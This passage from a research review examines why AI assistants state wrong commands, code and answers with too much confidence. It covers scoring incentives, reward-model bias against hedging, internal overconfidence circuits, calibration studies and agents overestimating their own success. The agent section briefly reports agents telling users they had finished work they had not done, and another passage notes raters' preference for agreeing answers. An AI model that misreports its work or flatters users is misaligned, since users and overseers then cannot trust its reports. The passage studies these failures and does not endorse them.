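| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if each error subtracted a point. The questions in these runs didn't mention any scoring rule. When the researchers added one, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, though not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

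The arithmetic is sound and the benchmarks' scoring rules are public, but no one has proven how much of an assistant's guessing comes from those rules. Kalai and colleagues changed the prompts and the scoring of finished models, but they didn't train one model under each rule and compare the results.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the explanation altogether. They argue that false statements follow from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current assistants. In their account, a transformer continues patterns in text and always has to produce a next word, so it cannot detect that it lacks the facts or abstain from answering. Their evidence is a separate program that checks each answer against a structured set of facts and makes the system abstain if the answer fails. They report that the system gave no false answers with this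 check in place.

Part of this objection is weak. A transformer can also produce the words "I don't know", and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to do so. The models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues did so more often when the penalty for errors was higher. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, so they carry some usable information about a model's reliability. The success of an outside check also doesn't show that incentives have no effect. The database-and-calculator system that Kalai and colleagues describe avoids errors in much the same way. But Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that better scoring can't supply a missing fact. At best, it would lead a model to answer "I don't know" when asked whether Hugo has a `--time` option.

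According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can be right about every possible input. This makes some errors unavoidable, but it doesn't explain why models state them with assurance, since a model that is sometimes wrong can still express uncertainty.

Other critics agree that incentives matter but think Kalai and colleagues identify the wrong ones. Wei Xing, an academic writing for The Conversation, argues that users want confident answers to any question and that models need more computing power to work out whether they are certain enough to answer. Dan Klein, a UC Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction and completed tasks, none of which is the same as truth. If these opinions are correct,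 new benchmark rules would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

Scoring helps explain why a model offers a doubtful command when it could decline, but it explains much less about why the command comes without a warning. When a benchmark runs a model's code, a sentence such as "this may not work on older versions" does not affect the score. The missing warning more likely comes from the stage of training in which people compare the wording of answers.

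### Raters who mark down hedging

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike a certain way of writing, the assistant learns to avoid it.

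Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's." Because the city was missing, the score could depend only on the phrasing. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at datasets of human preferences that developers had used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of the answers they chose. In direct comparisons, people picked hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatically certain ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than towards certainty.

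The reward model scored plain wording highest, which fits how assistants give commands. The ChatGPT answer that Oakley examined, for example, simply told the user to run its commands.

The differences in the human choices are small. In another part of the study, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%, so people may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong. The test of the reward model avoids this problem, but it covers only one model and only questions about capitals. All the assistants in the study date from 2023 or earlier.

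Later work supports the finding that post-training can make confidence less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Leng and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can make models more overconfident when they state their confidence in words. But Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that such training reduces falsehoods, particularly common misconceptions. Post-training can therefore make an assistant more accurate but worse at judging when it is wrong. Some researchers have instead rewarded models for well-calibrated confidence, with results covered later.

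Raters' preferences may also partly explain why assistants go along with false assumptions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people prefer answers that agree with them. Someone who asks which option shows the build time already believes that one exists, so an answer that names one agrees with them. Nobody has shown that this happens with commands, but if it does, it would add to the effect of the other causes.

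Naboulsi tried to test whether reward produces the falsehoods. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% in post-trained ones. A simple preference model used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed. It rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations, and a careless rater might well do the same.

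But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase invention most in the situations that most encourage it, and this didn't happen. With twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised the chance to 83%, but the effect still didn't appear. Post-trained models may simply follow instructions more closely, and so supply citations when asked. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven." Naboulsi says that settling the matter would require changing the reward during training.

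### Overconfidence inside the model

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three collections of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

To find the source of the confidence rating, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They then compared the model's internal activity in the two versions, focusing on cases where the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

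A small part of each network accounted for most of the difference. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce more than 85% of the effect at best, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of the internal preference for high ratings. Each model used largely the same parts for all three collections of questions. These parts responded to the model having given an answer, largely regardless of whether it was right. Zhao and colleagues also found that they differ from the parts that retrieve facts. The confidence figure therefore does not directly measure what the model has stored about the question.

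They then reduced the activity of the ten most important components while the model was rating its answers. On one collection, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. Changing these components changed the ratings, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. The improvement was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where ECE fell by about a third for Qwen and just over half for Llama.

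On the first collection, a gentler adjustment of Llama gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161) than the stronger one. The stronger adjustment probably brought average confidence closer to the success rate but discarded some of the information about which answers were right. Zhao and colleagues also report that adjusting too strongly suppresses useful signals.

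This research describes how overconfidence arises inside a model, so it is compatible with explanations based on training. Zhao and colleagues think post-training may have strengthened the mechanism, but they couldn't check because they studied only post-trained models. The evidence also comes from numerical confidence ratings that the researchers asked for. Users who request a command rarely ask for a rating, and nobody has shown that the same components make a model write "Run this:" without a caveat.

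### Commands that the assistant has not run

A person who recommends a command has often used it, but a chat assistant usually hasn't run the one it recommends, at least not on the user's computer. It produces both the command and the description of what the command will print by predicting text. Even an assistant that can run code typically does so on a separate machine, which may have a different operating system and won't have the user's files, settings or logs.

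The assistant may lack the information it needs to choose correctly. Kalai and colleagues mention errors that depend on facts outside the conversation, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines. The same problem arises when a user asks for a command without naming the operating system or version. Asking the user would be sensible, but the assistant gets no credit for a question on a benchmark that accepts only a finished answer.

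An untested command is obviously less certain than a tested one. It's harder to say how many errors a test run would prevent, and that depends on the type of error. Running `hugo --time serve` once would have exposed the invented option immediately. The 365-day search of the Mac's log runs without an error, so testing it would not have helped. Test runs therefore catch the errors that users would soon notice themselves, but help much less with silent failures.

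### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI says it ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. By that standard, inventing a Hugo option was worse than admitting to not knowing of one.

Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and their penalty rule shows why. If a right answer is worth 1 point and no answer is worth 0, any penalty for a wrong answer produces the same order. With a 1-point penalty, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. A 99-point penalty raises that threshold to 99%. The lower threshold might suit a command that only reads a log, and the higher one a command that deletes files, but the ranking is the same for both. It also leaves out commands given with a warning, which are often the most useful thing an unsure assistant could offer.

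## Do models know when a command or piece of code they wrote is wrong?

An assistant can warn about a doubtful command, or decline to give it, only if its model contains information that distinguishes doubtful commands from sound ones. Models do contain some, but it is often weak, and their stated confidence percentages are usually far too high. The most direct evidence on shell commands comes from three small models. The other evidence comes from Python code, factual questions, games and mathematics.

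### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model already computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, as it generates an answer. To get a single figure for a whole command, researchers either average these probabilities or multiply them, and the results can differ widely. For a command of 20 tokens at 95% each, the average is 95% and the product is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

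Neither figure is the probability that the command works. `ls -la` and `ls -al` do the same thing, so a model split between them gives each a low probability even though both are right. A mistake can also get a high probability because it is common. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) give the example of a buggy line of Python that GPT-3.5 wrote with an average probability of 91% per token. They tested thousands of lines, and only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed.

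Anyone with a chat window can get a model's verbalised confidence by asking how sure it is, usually in a separate request after it has answered. But models tend to give the same few high numbers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models typically stated between 90% and 100% confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities varied more, and were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. One variation is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the measure of confidence.

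The confidence a model states also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. If the same is true of commands, an assistant asked how sure it is of a command it just gave will overstate its confidence.

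Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This works with any model, but it takes more computation, and someone has to decide whether two differently written commands count as a match. It also reveals only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If a model recommended the nonexistent `hugo --time serve` every time, this method would assign that command full confidence.

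A probe is a small, separate program that predicts whether a model's answer is right. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes, instead of the model's words. Researchers train the probe on activations from many answers, each marked right or wrong. They need access to the network and a supply of checked answers, so an ordinary ChatGPT user can't build one.

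### From factual questions to code

Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models could partly predict which questions they would get right. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues cite that paper in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025) as evidence that a model's internal measures of confidence predict its performance fairly well.

Good calibration was harder to achieve on code. Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two other models of the time on writing short functions, completing single lines in real projects and repairing one-line bugs. The models were well calibrated at predicting the next token, which is what pretraining teaches, but much less so when the whole line or function had to work. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities then ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. On line completion, where about 30% of the answers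 passed the tests, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.35 to 0.42.

The researchers then rescaled the figures using known results. Their method, called Platt scaling, replaces a confidence p with

1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)), where x = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and chooses a and b to fit answers that someone has already checked. If answers with 90% confidence have worked 60% of the time, the formula turns later figures of 90% into something near 60%. On average, rescaling reduced ECE from 0.32 to 0.03.

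Much of that improvement is less useful than it looks. When a confidence measure contains no information about which answers are right, the best fit gives every answer the overall success rate. ECE is then close to zero, as in the earlier example of an assistant that gave 60% to all ten commands. Spiess and colleagues therefore also report a skill score, which compares the Brier score B with the score from always stating the success rate r:

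skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who always states the success rate scores 0. After rescaling, token probability scored 0.07 to 0.09 on line completion, while verbalised confidence and the true-or-false question had no skill. The best score on any task was 0.15. These scores are modest, although Spiess and colleagues note that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

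A formula that corrects confidence on one kind of task can also fail on another. When Spiess and colleagues applied the formula for completing lines to writing functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, which is much worse than always stating the overall success rate as the confidence. A correction based on file commands might similarly make confidence in network commands less accurate.

### Working code and secure code

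Siddiq and colleagues had three newer models write 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks chosen because they are prone to security flaws. After each program, the researchers asked the model how confident it was that the program worked and, separately, that it was secure, then tested both. A program counted as secure only if it worked and withstood an attack. On average, about 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs met that standard, 17% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 6% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's.

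In the main results, stated confidence that code was secure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.463 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.254 for Gemini and 0.414 for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues also report False Trust, the share of all programs that were insecure but received at least 80% confidence, which was 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 17.5% for Gemini and 38.3% for Qwen.

If someone accepted only the GPT-4o-mini programs with at least 80% confidence, at least 70% of the accepted programs would be insecure. Insecure programs with that level of confidence made up 34% of the model's total, while secure programs at all confidence levels made up only 14%. Token probability was even more poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.8 for the two models that provided it.

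The study then compares confidence that code works with confidence that it is secure, and single programs with real software projects. Its security figures for single programs are lower here than in the main results, and it doesn't explain why, so the columns below are best compared with each other rather than with the main results. Each cell gives the ECE, then False Trust.

| Model | Function, single programs | Security, single programs | Security, real projects |
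|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57, 63% | 0.41, 17% | 0.70, 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43, 44% | 0.16, 10% | 0.72, 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.77, 83% | 0.24, 9% | 0.73, 74% |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models estimate whether their code is secure more reliably than whether it works. But the security estimates may have been closer to the truth simply because they were lower and most of the programs were insecure. Adding the overconfidence gap to the success rate gives average confidence, which for function was between 91% and 97% for all three models, although only 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs worked, 54% of Gemini's and 14% of Qwen's. For security, average confidence was 54%, 24% and 26%, respectively. The study doesn't report an AUROC, which would help show whether the models could tell secure programs from insecure ones.

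The models' near-certainty about whether code works matters more for commands. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that whether a program works depends on conditions that aren't in the model's input, such as missing software or the machine's configuration, whereas many security flaws are visible in the code itself. Terminal commands also depend on the user's computer.

The tests on real projects used 125 tasks in C, Java, PHP and Python. In each task, the model received a description of a known vulnerability and relevant files, and had to write a patch. Only 7 to 16% of the patches were secure, yet the models' average confidence in their security rose to between 79% and 86%. The task may partly explain this high confidence, because each model was judging code it had just written as a security fix.

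Part of the rise in ECE also comes from the scoring, which counted a patch as insecure if it prevented the project from building. Such patches account for 45 to 82% of the rise, depending on the model. Among patches that let the project build, ECE was 0.50 to 0.52, which is much worse than Gemini's 0.254 on single programs but only slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.463.

### Bash, SQL and Python tasks

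The closest direct evidence on shell commands comes from *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026). It tested three open coding models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 200 Bash tasks, 1,014 SQL (database query) tasks and 971 Python tasks. In each Bash task, a model entered one command at a time and saw the output, with a limit of ten turns.

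The researchers compared four ways of predicting whether an attempt had succeeded:

- the average token probability over the whole attempt, rescaled
- 48 measurements of how token probability changed during the attempt
- 28 measurements of how the model's activations changed from one stage of the attempt to the next
- a probe of the activations at the moments when the model had just written a command

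The probe works in four steps:

1. At the last token of each command, before the command runs, it takes the activations from the network's final layer. For the largest model, this is a list of 5,120 numbers.
2. It averages the lists from all the commands in the attempt, leaving out the final instruction to submit. Otherwise it could learn to recognize that instruction instead of good work.
3. It reduces the average to 64 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between attempts as possible.
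4. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers by a weight learned from earlier attempts, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of success, which Platt scaling then adjusts.

Mammen and colleagues fitted all of this on four-fifths of the tasks and tested it on the remaining fifth, then rotated the groups until they had a prediction for every task. The table gives the AUROC for each method on the Bash tasks.

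| Model (Bash tasks solved) | Token probability | Changes in token probability | Changes in activations | Probe at commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (33.5%) | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (30.3%) | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (22.5%) | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |

For the largest model, the probe's advantage over token probability shows even more clearly in the skill scores. Always stating 33.5% would give a Brier score of 0.223. Token probability scored 0.218, a skill of only 0.02, while the probe scored 0.162, a skill of 0.27.

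The DeepSeek results on Bash are another reason not to rely on ECE. Token probability had an ECE of 0.006, the lowest for any method on the Bash tasks, but its AUROC of 0.482 was no better than guessing. Rescaling had presumably moved nearly every confidence score close to the overall success rate.

The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and language, scoring 0.79 to 0.84 on SQL and 0.71 to 0.78 on Python. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where the probe scored 0.650, lower than the methods that track changes in token probability (0.698) and in activations (0.727). This may be chance, because DeepSeek solved only about 45 Bash tasks, and with so few successes the margin of error on each AUROC is roughly 0.1 in either direction.

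Even the good results don't show that the models could tell users which commands to distrust. Mammen and colleagues never asked the models how confident they were, and what a model says may not reflect the information in its activations. The probe also predicts whether a whole attempt succeeds, not whether a single command does. It averages over commands that the model wrote after seeing earlier output, so it may be picking up the effects of error messages. The researchers suggest that a probe could stop a bad command before it runs, but they tested theirs on whole attempts. It would have much less information from a chat assistant that offers one command without having run anything.

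### Confidence after a poor performance

Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks. One task was to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches without feedback. The table gives the average number of sketches.

| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

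Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. ChatGPT started with a reasonable estimate but also became more confident for no good reason.

Not every model did this. In two trivia games, Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates moved closer to its real scores afterwards, though it was still overconfident. In the first game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated itself both before and after playing. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, Bittel writes that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations, but Haiku's results contradict this.

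These chatbots are old, and none of the tasks involved commands. The chatbots also lacked the feedback that an error message gives an assistant, so their situation is more like that of an assistant whose command fails silently.

### Current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures whether recent models decline to answer factual questions when they don't know the answer. The original test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Software engineering is one of its subjects, but the test doesn't involve running commands. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, divided by the number it answers wrongly, answers only partly or declines.

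The lowest rate in version 1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon had less knowledge than Fable or a higher threshold for answering, but a user who acted on one of its answers would have been misled less often.

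In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had improved from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures predate version 1.1 and aren't directly comparable with Gemini's. Anthropic reports that its new Mythos 5.1, by contrast, declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

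A low rate alone doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalised confidence in 15 models from earlier in 2026 and before. The models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated a probability for each answer. Some of the answers were nearly impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

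Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models. Today's models can therefore be well calibrated, at least on questions with four options, but a new model isn't necessarily so.

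On much harder work, the model's stated confidence is again far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its estimates averaged 61.7% for the 87 problems in the main analysis, but it solved nine (10.3%). The estimates still partly distinguished the problems it solved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.714), and four of the nine solved problems were among the 17 with estimates of 75% or more.

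The model made these estimates before it tried the problems, so they are forecasts, not judgments of finished answers. Selecting problems with high estimates also exaggerates the gap, because any such selection will contain a disproportionate number of overestimates. The study has no data on problems the model rated below 50%.

### Plain-language instructions

None of these studies measured confidence in ordinary how-to answers, such as the steps for changing a phone setting or selling a share of an apartment. This would be harder to measure than confidence in code, because researchers would have to rely on a judge like the one Chang and colleagues trained, and the judge's mistakes would distort the calibration figures.

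The distortion could be large. That judge failed about 19% of the procedures that people passed, so an assistant that was always right and always 100% confident would appear to have an overconfidence gap of about 0.19. The judge also passed a similar share of the procedures that people failed, so an assistant that correctly gave 0% confidence to its bad instructions would look underconfident by about as much.

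## Can agents tell whether they have completed a task?

An agent can check its work better than a chat assistant that has never run the command it recommends. It sees error messages, can reread the files it has changed and can often run tests. But most agents that researchers have studied expected far more success than they achieved, and many told users they had done work that they hadn't. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming tasks, in which agents run many commands, rather than from everyday procedures.

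### Reviewing a finished patch

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate the chance of success at several points in the same task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent repairs or extends real software by writing a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patches average 107 lines across about four files. Three models from late 2025 did the tasks, and a second agent running the same model made the estimates.

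Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the patch and the changed code. In another version of the review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Each cell in the last three columns gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
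|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

All nine averages are too high, by 20 to 77 percentage points. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

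All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before starting the work than in the ordinary review, even though the reviewer could see the patch. One task required a new dark-mode setting for the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the patch would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, and the agent had no way to look it up. The reviewer saw a new option and sensible-looking version checks, wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave the patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed.

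Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch leads the reviewer to focus on whether the code looks plausible instead of on what makes the task hard. A guessed name can look as convincing in a patch as the invented `--time` option did in a command. They don't say whether a wrong name caused this failure.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 at review, and Claude's intervals overlapped as much. Three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight, so agreement among three models isn't conclusive. After the agents saw the patch, average confidence rose only for GPT, by three points, and fell for the other two. The safer conclusion is that reviewing the finished work gave the agents no measurable advantage.

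In a smaller test on 25 tasks, the estimates were too high whichever model had written the patch, so a bias towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. Both models gave GPT's patches higher estimates. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also showed the second agent the unfinished work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. If that agent's confidence fell on tasks that were going to fail, a user could stop them early or ask a person to step in.

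Confidence fell on 97% of Claude's jobs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much on jobs that later succeeded as on jobs that later failed. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. Average confidence for the two groups stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successful jobs, by 46 points compared with 38. At the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was below its real success rate of 27%, so it was no longer overconfident on average, but its estimates barely separated successes from failures (AUROC 0.52). Stopping the jobs with the lowest confidence would have stopped jobs that would have succeeded and jobs that would have failed almost equally. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

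Long web searches give a similar result. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a search gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. Their confidence at the final step was better calibrated, though still much too high, and it came too late to save the effort of a failed search.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

All three models gave lower estimates of success in the bug-finding review. In one task for OpenLibrary, an online library catalog, the patch had to make a book identifier appear in search results. It added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further and noticed that later code would leave the new field out of the output. It estimated 25%, and the patch failed.

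Across the 100 tasks, this review reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. It also took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

When most patches fail, a reviewer can improve its calibration by lowering all its estimates, without getting better at telling which patches work. GPT's reviewer lowered its estimates almost equally, by 11 points for successful patches and 12 points for failed ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so looking for bugs may have helped those two models tell successful patches from failed ones. But with so few successes, differences of this size could be chance.

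A formula can lower an agent's confidence estimates with less work than asking it to look for bugs. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, the rescaling method described earlier, to GPT's ordinary reviews, the ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT looked for bugs. They don't say which tasks they used to fit the formula, and the 0.01 understates the error if they tested it on the same ones. Rescaling also normally leaves the estimates in the same order, so GPT's AUROC would stay at 0.58 and the estimates would still do little to help a user find the patches that work.

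Even the best estimates, from Claude's bug-finding reviews, were less accurate than a constant guess. They had a Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better), while guessing 27% for every patch would have scored 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20.

A second opinion from another model wasn't much help. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding instructions, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those, though their disagreement on the rest at least gives a person a reason to look more closely.

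### Deciding which jobs to accept

An agent that can't judge finished work might still be able to identify tasks it should decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on this with models released between 2024 and late 2025.

In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one without trying it. The prompt included a warning that a failure would be "a very costly mistake." The models then attempted the tasks separately. All of them overestimated their success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that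 no model could solve a task before predicting its result. The figures may therefore not apply to models as people normally use them.

In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in sequence, each for one Python task. It could decline the job or accept it, gaining $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for a wrong one. It saw the result of each accepted job before the next offer, and the researchers instructed it to learn from its failures. For the main set of models, they used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They built 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine offers, so half of all offers were for unsolvable tasks.

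The stakes match the scoring rule with a 1-point penalty described earlier, so accepting a job pays on average only if the chance of success is above 50%. The average profit per offer is ½(s − u) dollars, where s is the share of solvable jobs the model accepts and u is the share of unsolvable jobs it accepts. A model that accepts every job earns nothing, one that accepts all the solvable jobs and no others earns 50 cents, and one that accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents. A model with some ability to tell the jobs apart can therefore earn more by becoming more selective, even if that ability never improves.

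The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this. By the fifth offer, it accepted only about half the jobs and its profits were rising, although its AUROC hadn't improved and its stated confidence had dropped only a little. The April 2025 model GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly zero profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. But even after eight offers, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

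Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models were reckless or chose sensibly based on bad estimates. They looked for a cutoff in each model's decisions, such as accepting every job with an estimated chance of success above 70% and declining the rest, and allowed the cutoff to change with the amount of money the model had. These cutoffs accounted for nearly all the decisions.

The cutoff also shows how a model weighs losses against gains. At a cutoff c, a rational decision maker with w dollars doesn't care whether it accepts or declines, so

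c × U(w + 1) + (1 − c) × U(w − 1) = U(w),

where U is the value it places on having a given amount of money. Suppose the model has nothing, its cutoff is 70%, and we set U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1. Then 0.7 + 0.3 × U(−1) = 0, and U(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar would matter more than twice as much to this model as gaining one. By this method, all the models turned out to be averse to risk. They still earned less than they could have, because their estimates of success were too high. Even a cautious cutoff lets a bad job through if the model's estimate for that job is high enough.

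The prompt may partly explain this result. The model had to write its percentage immediately before its decision, which probably made the two more likely to match. In ordinary use, an agent proceeds without writing a percentage, and its actions may be less consistent with the percentage it would give if asked.

### Estimates after every command

In the third experiment, agents worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another test of repairing real software. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually solving the task, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

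Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the agents' estimates to improve as they became familiar with the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models and settings tested, became much less overconfident. The final AUROC was significantly higher than the first in four of the ten. The Sonnet models quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative, but their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, which erased that gain. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

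The Claude model that Kaddour and colleagues tested lost confidence during the work, whereas the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment gained it. Barkan and colleagues got their estimates from the agent doing the job, while Kaddour and colleagues got theirs from a second agent, which they told to read the half-finished work and consider whether there were signs of confusion. An agent's confidence midway through a job may therefore depend more on how someone asks for it than on how the job is going.

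In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt a program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code, and then guessed their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, and their guesses had little to do with how well they had done on a given program.

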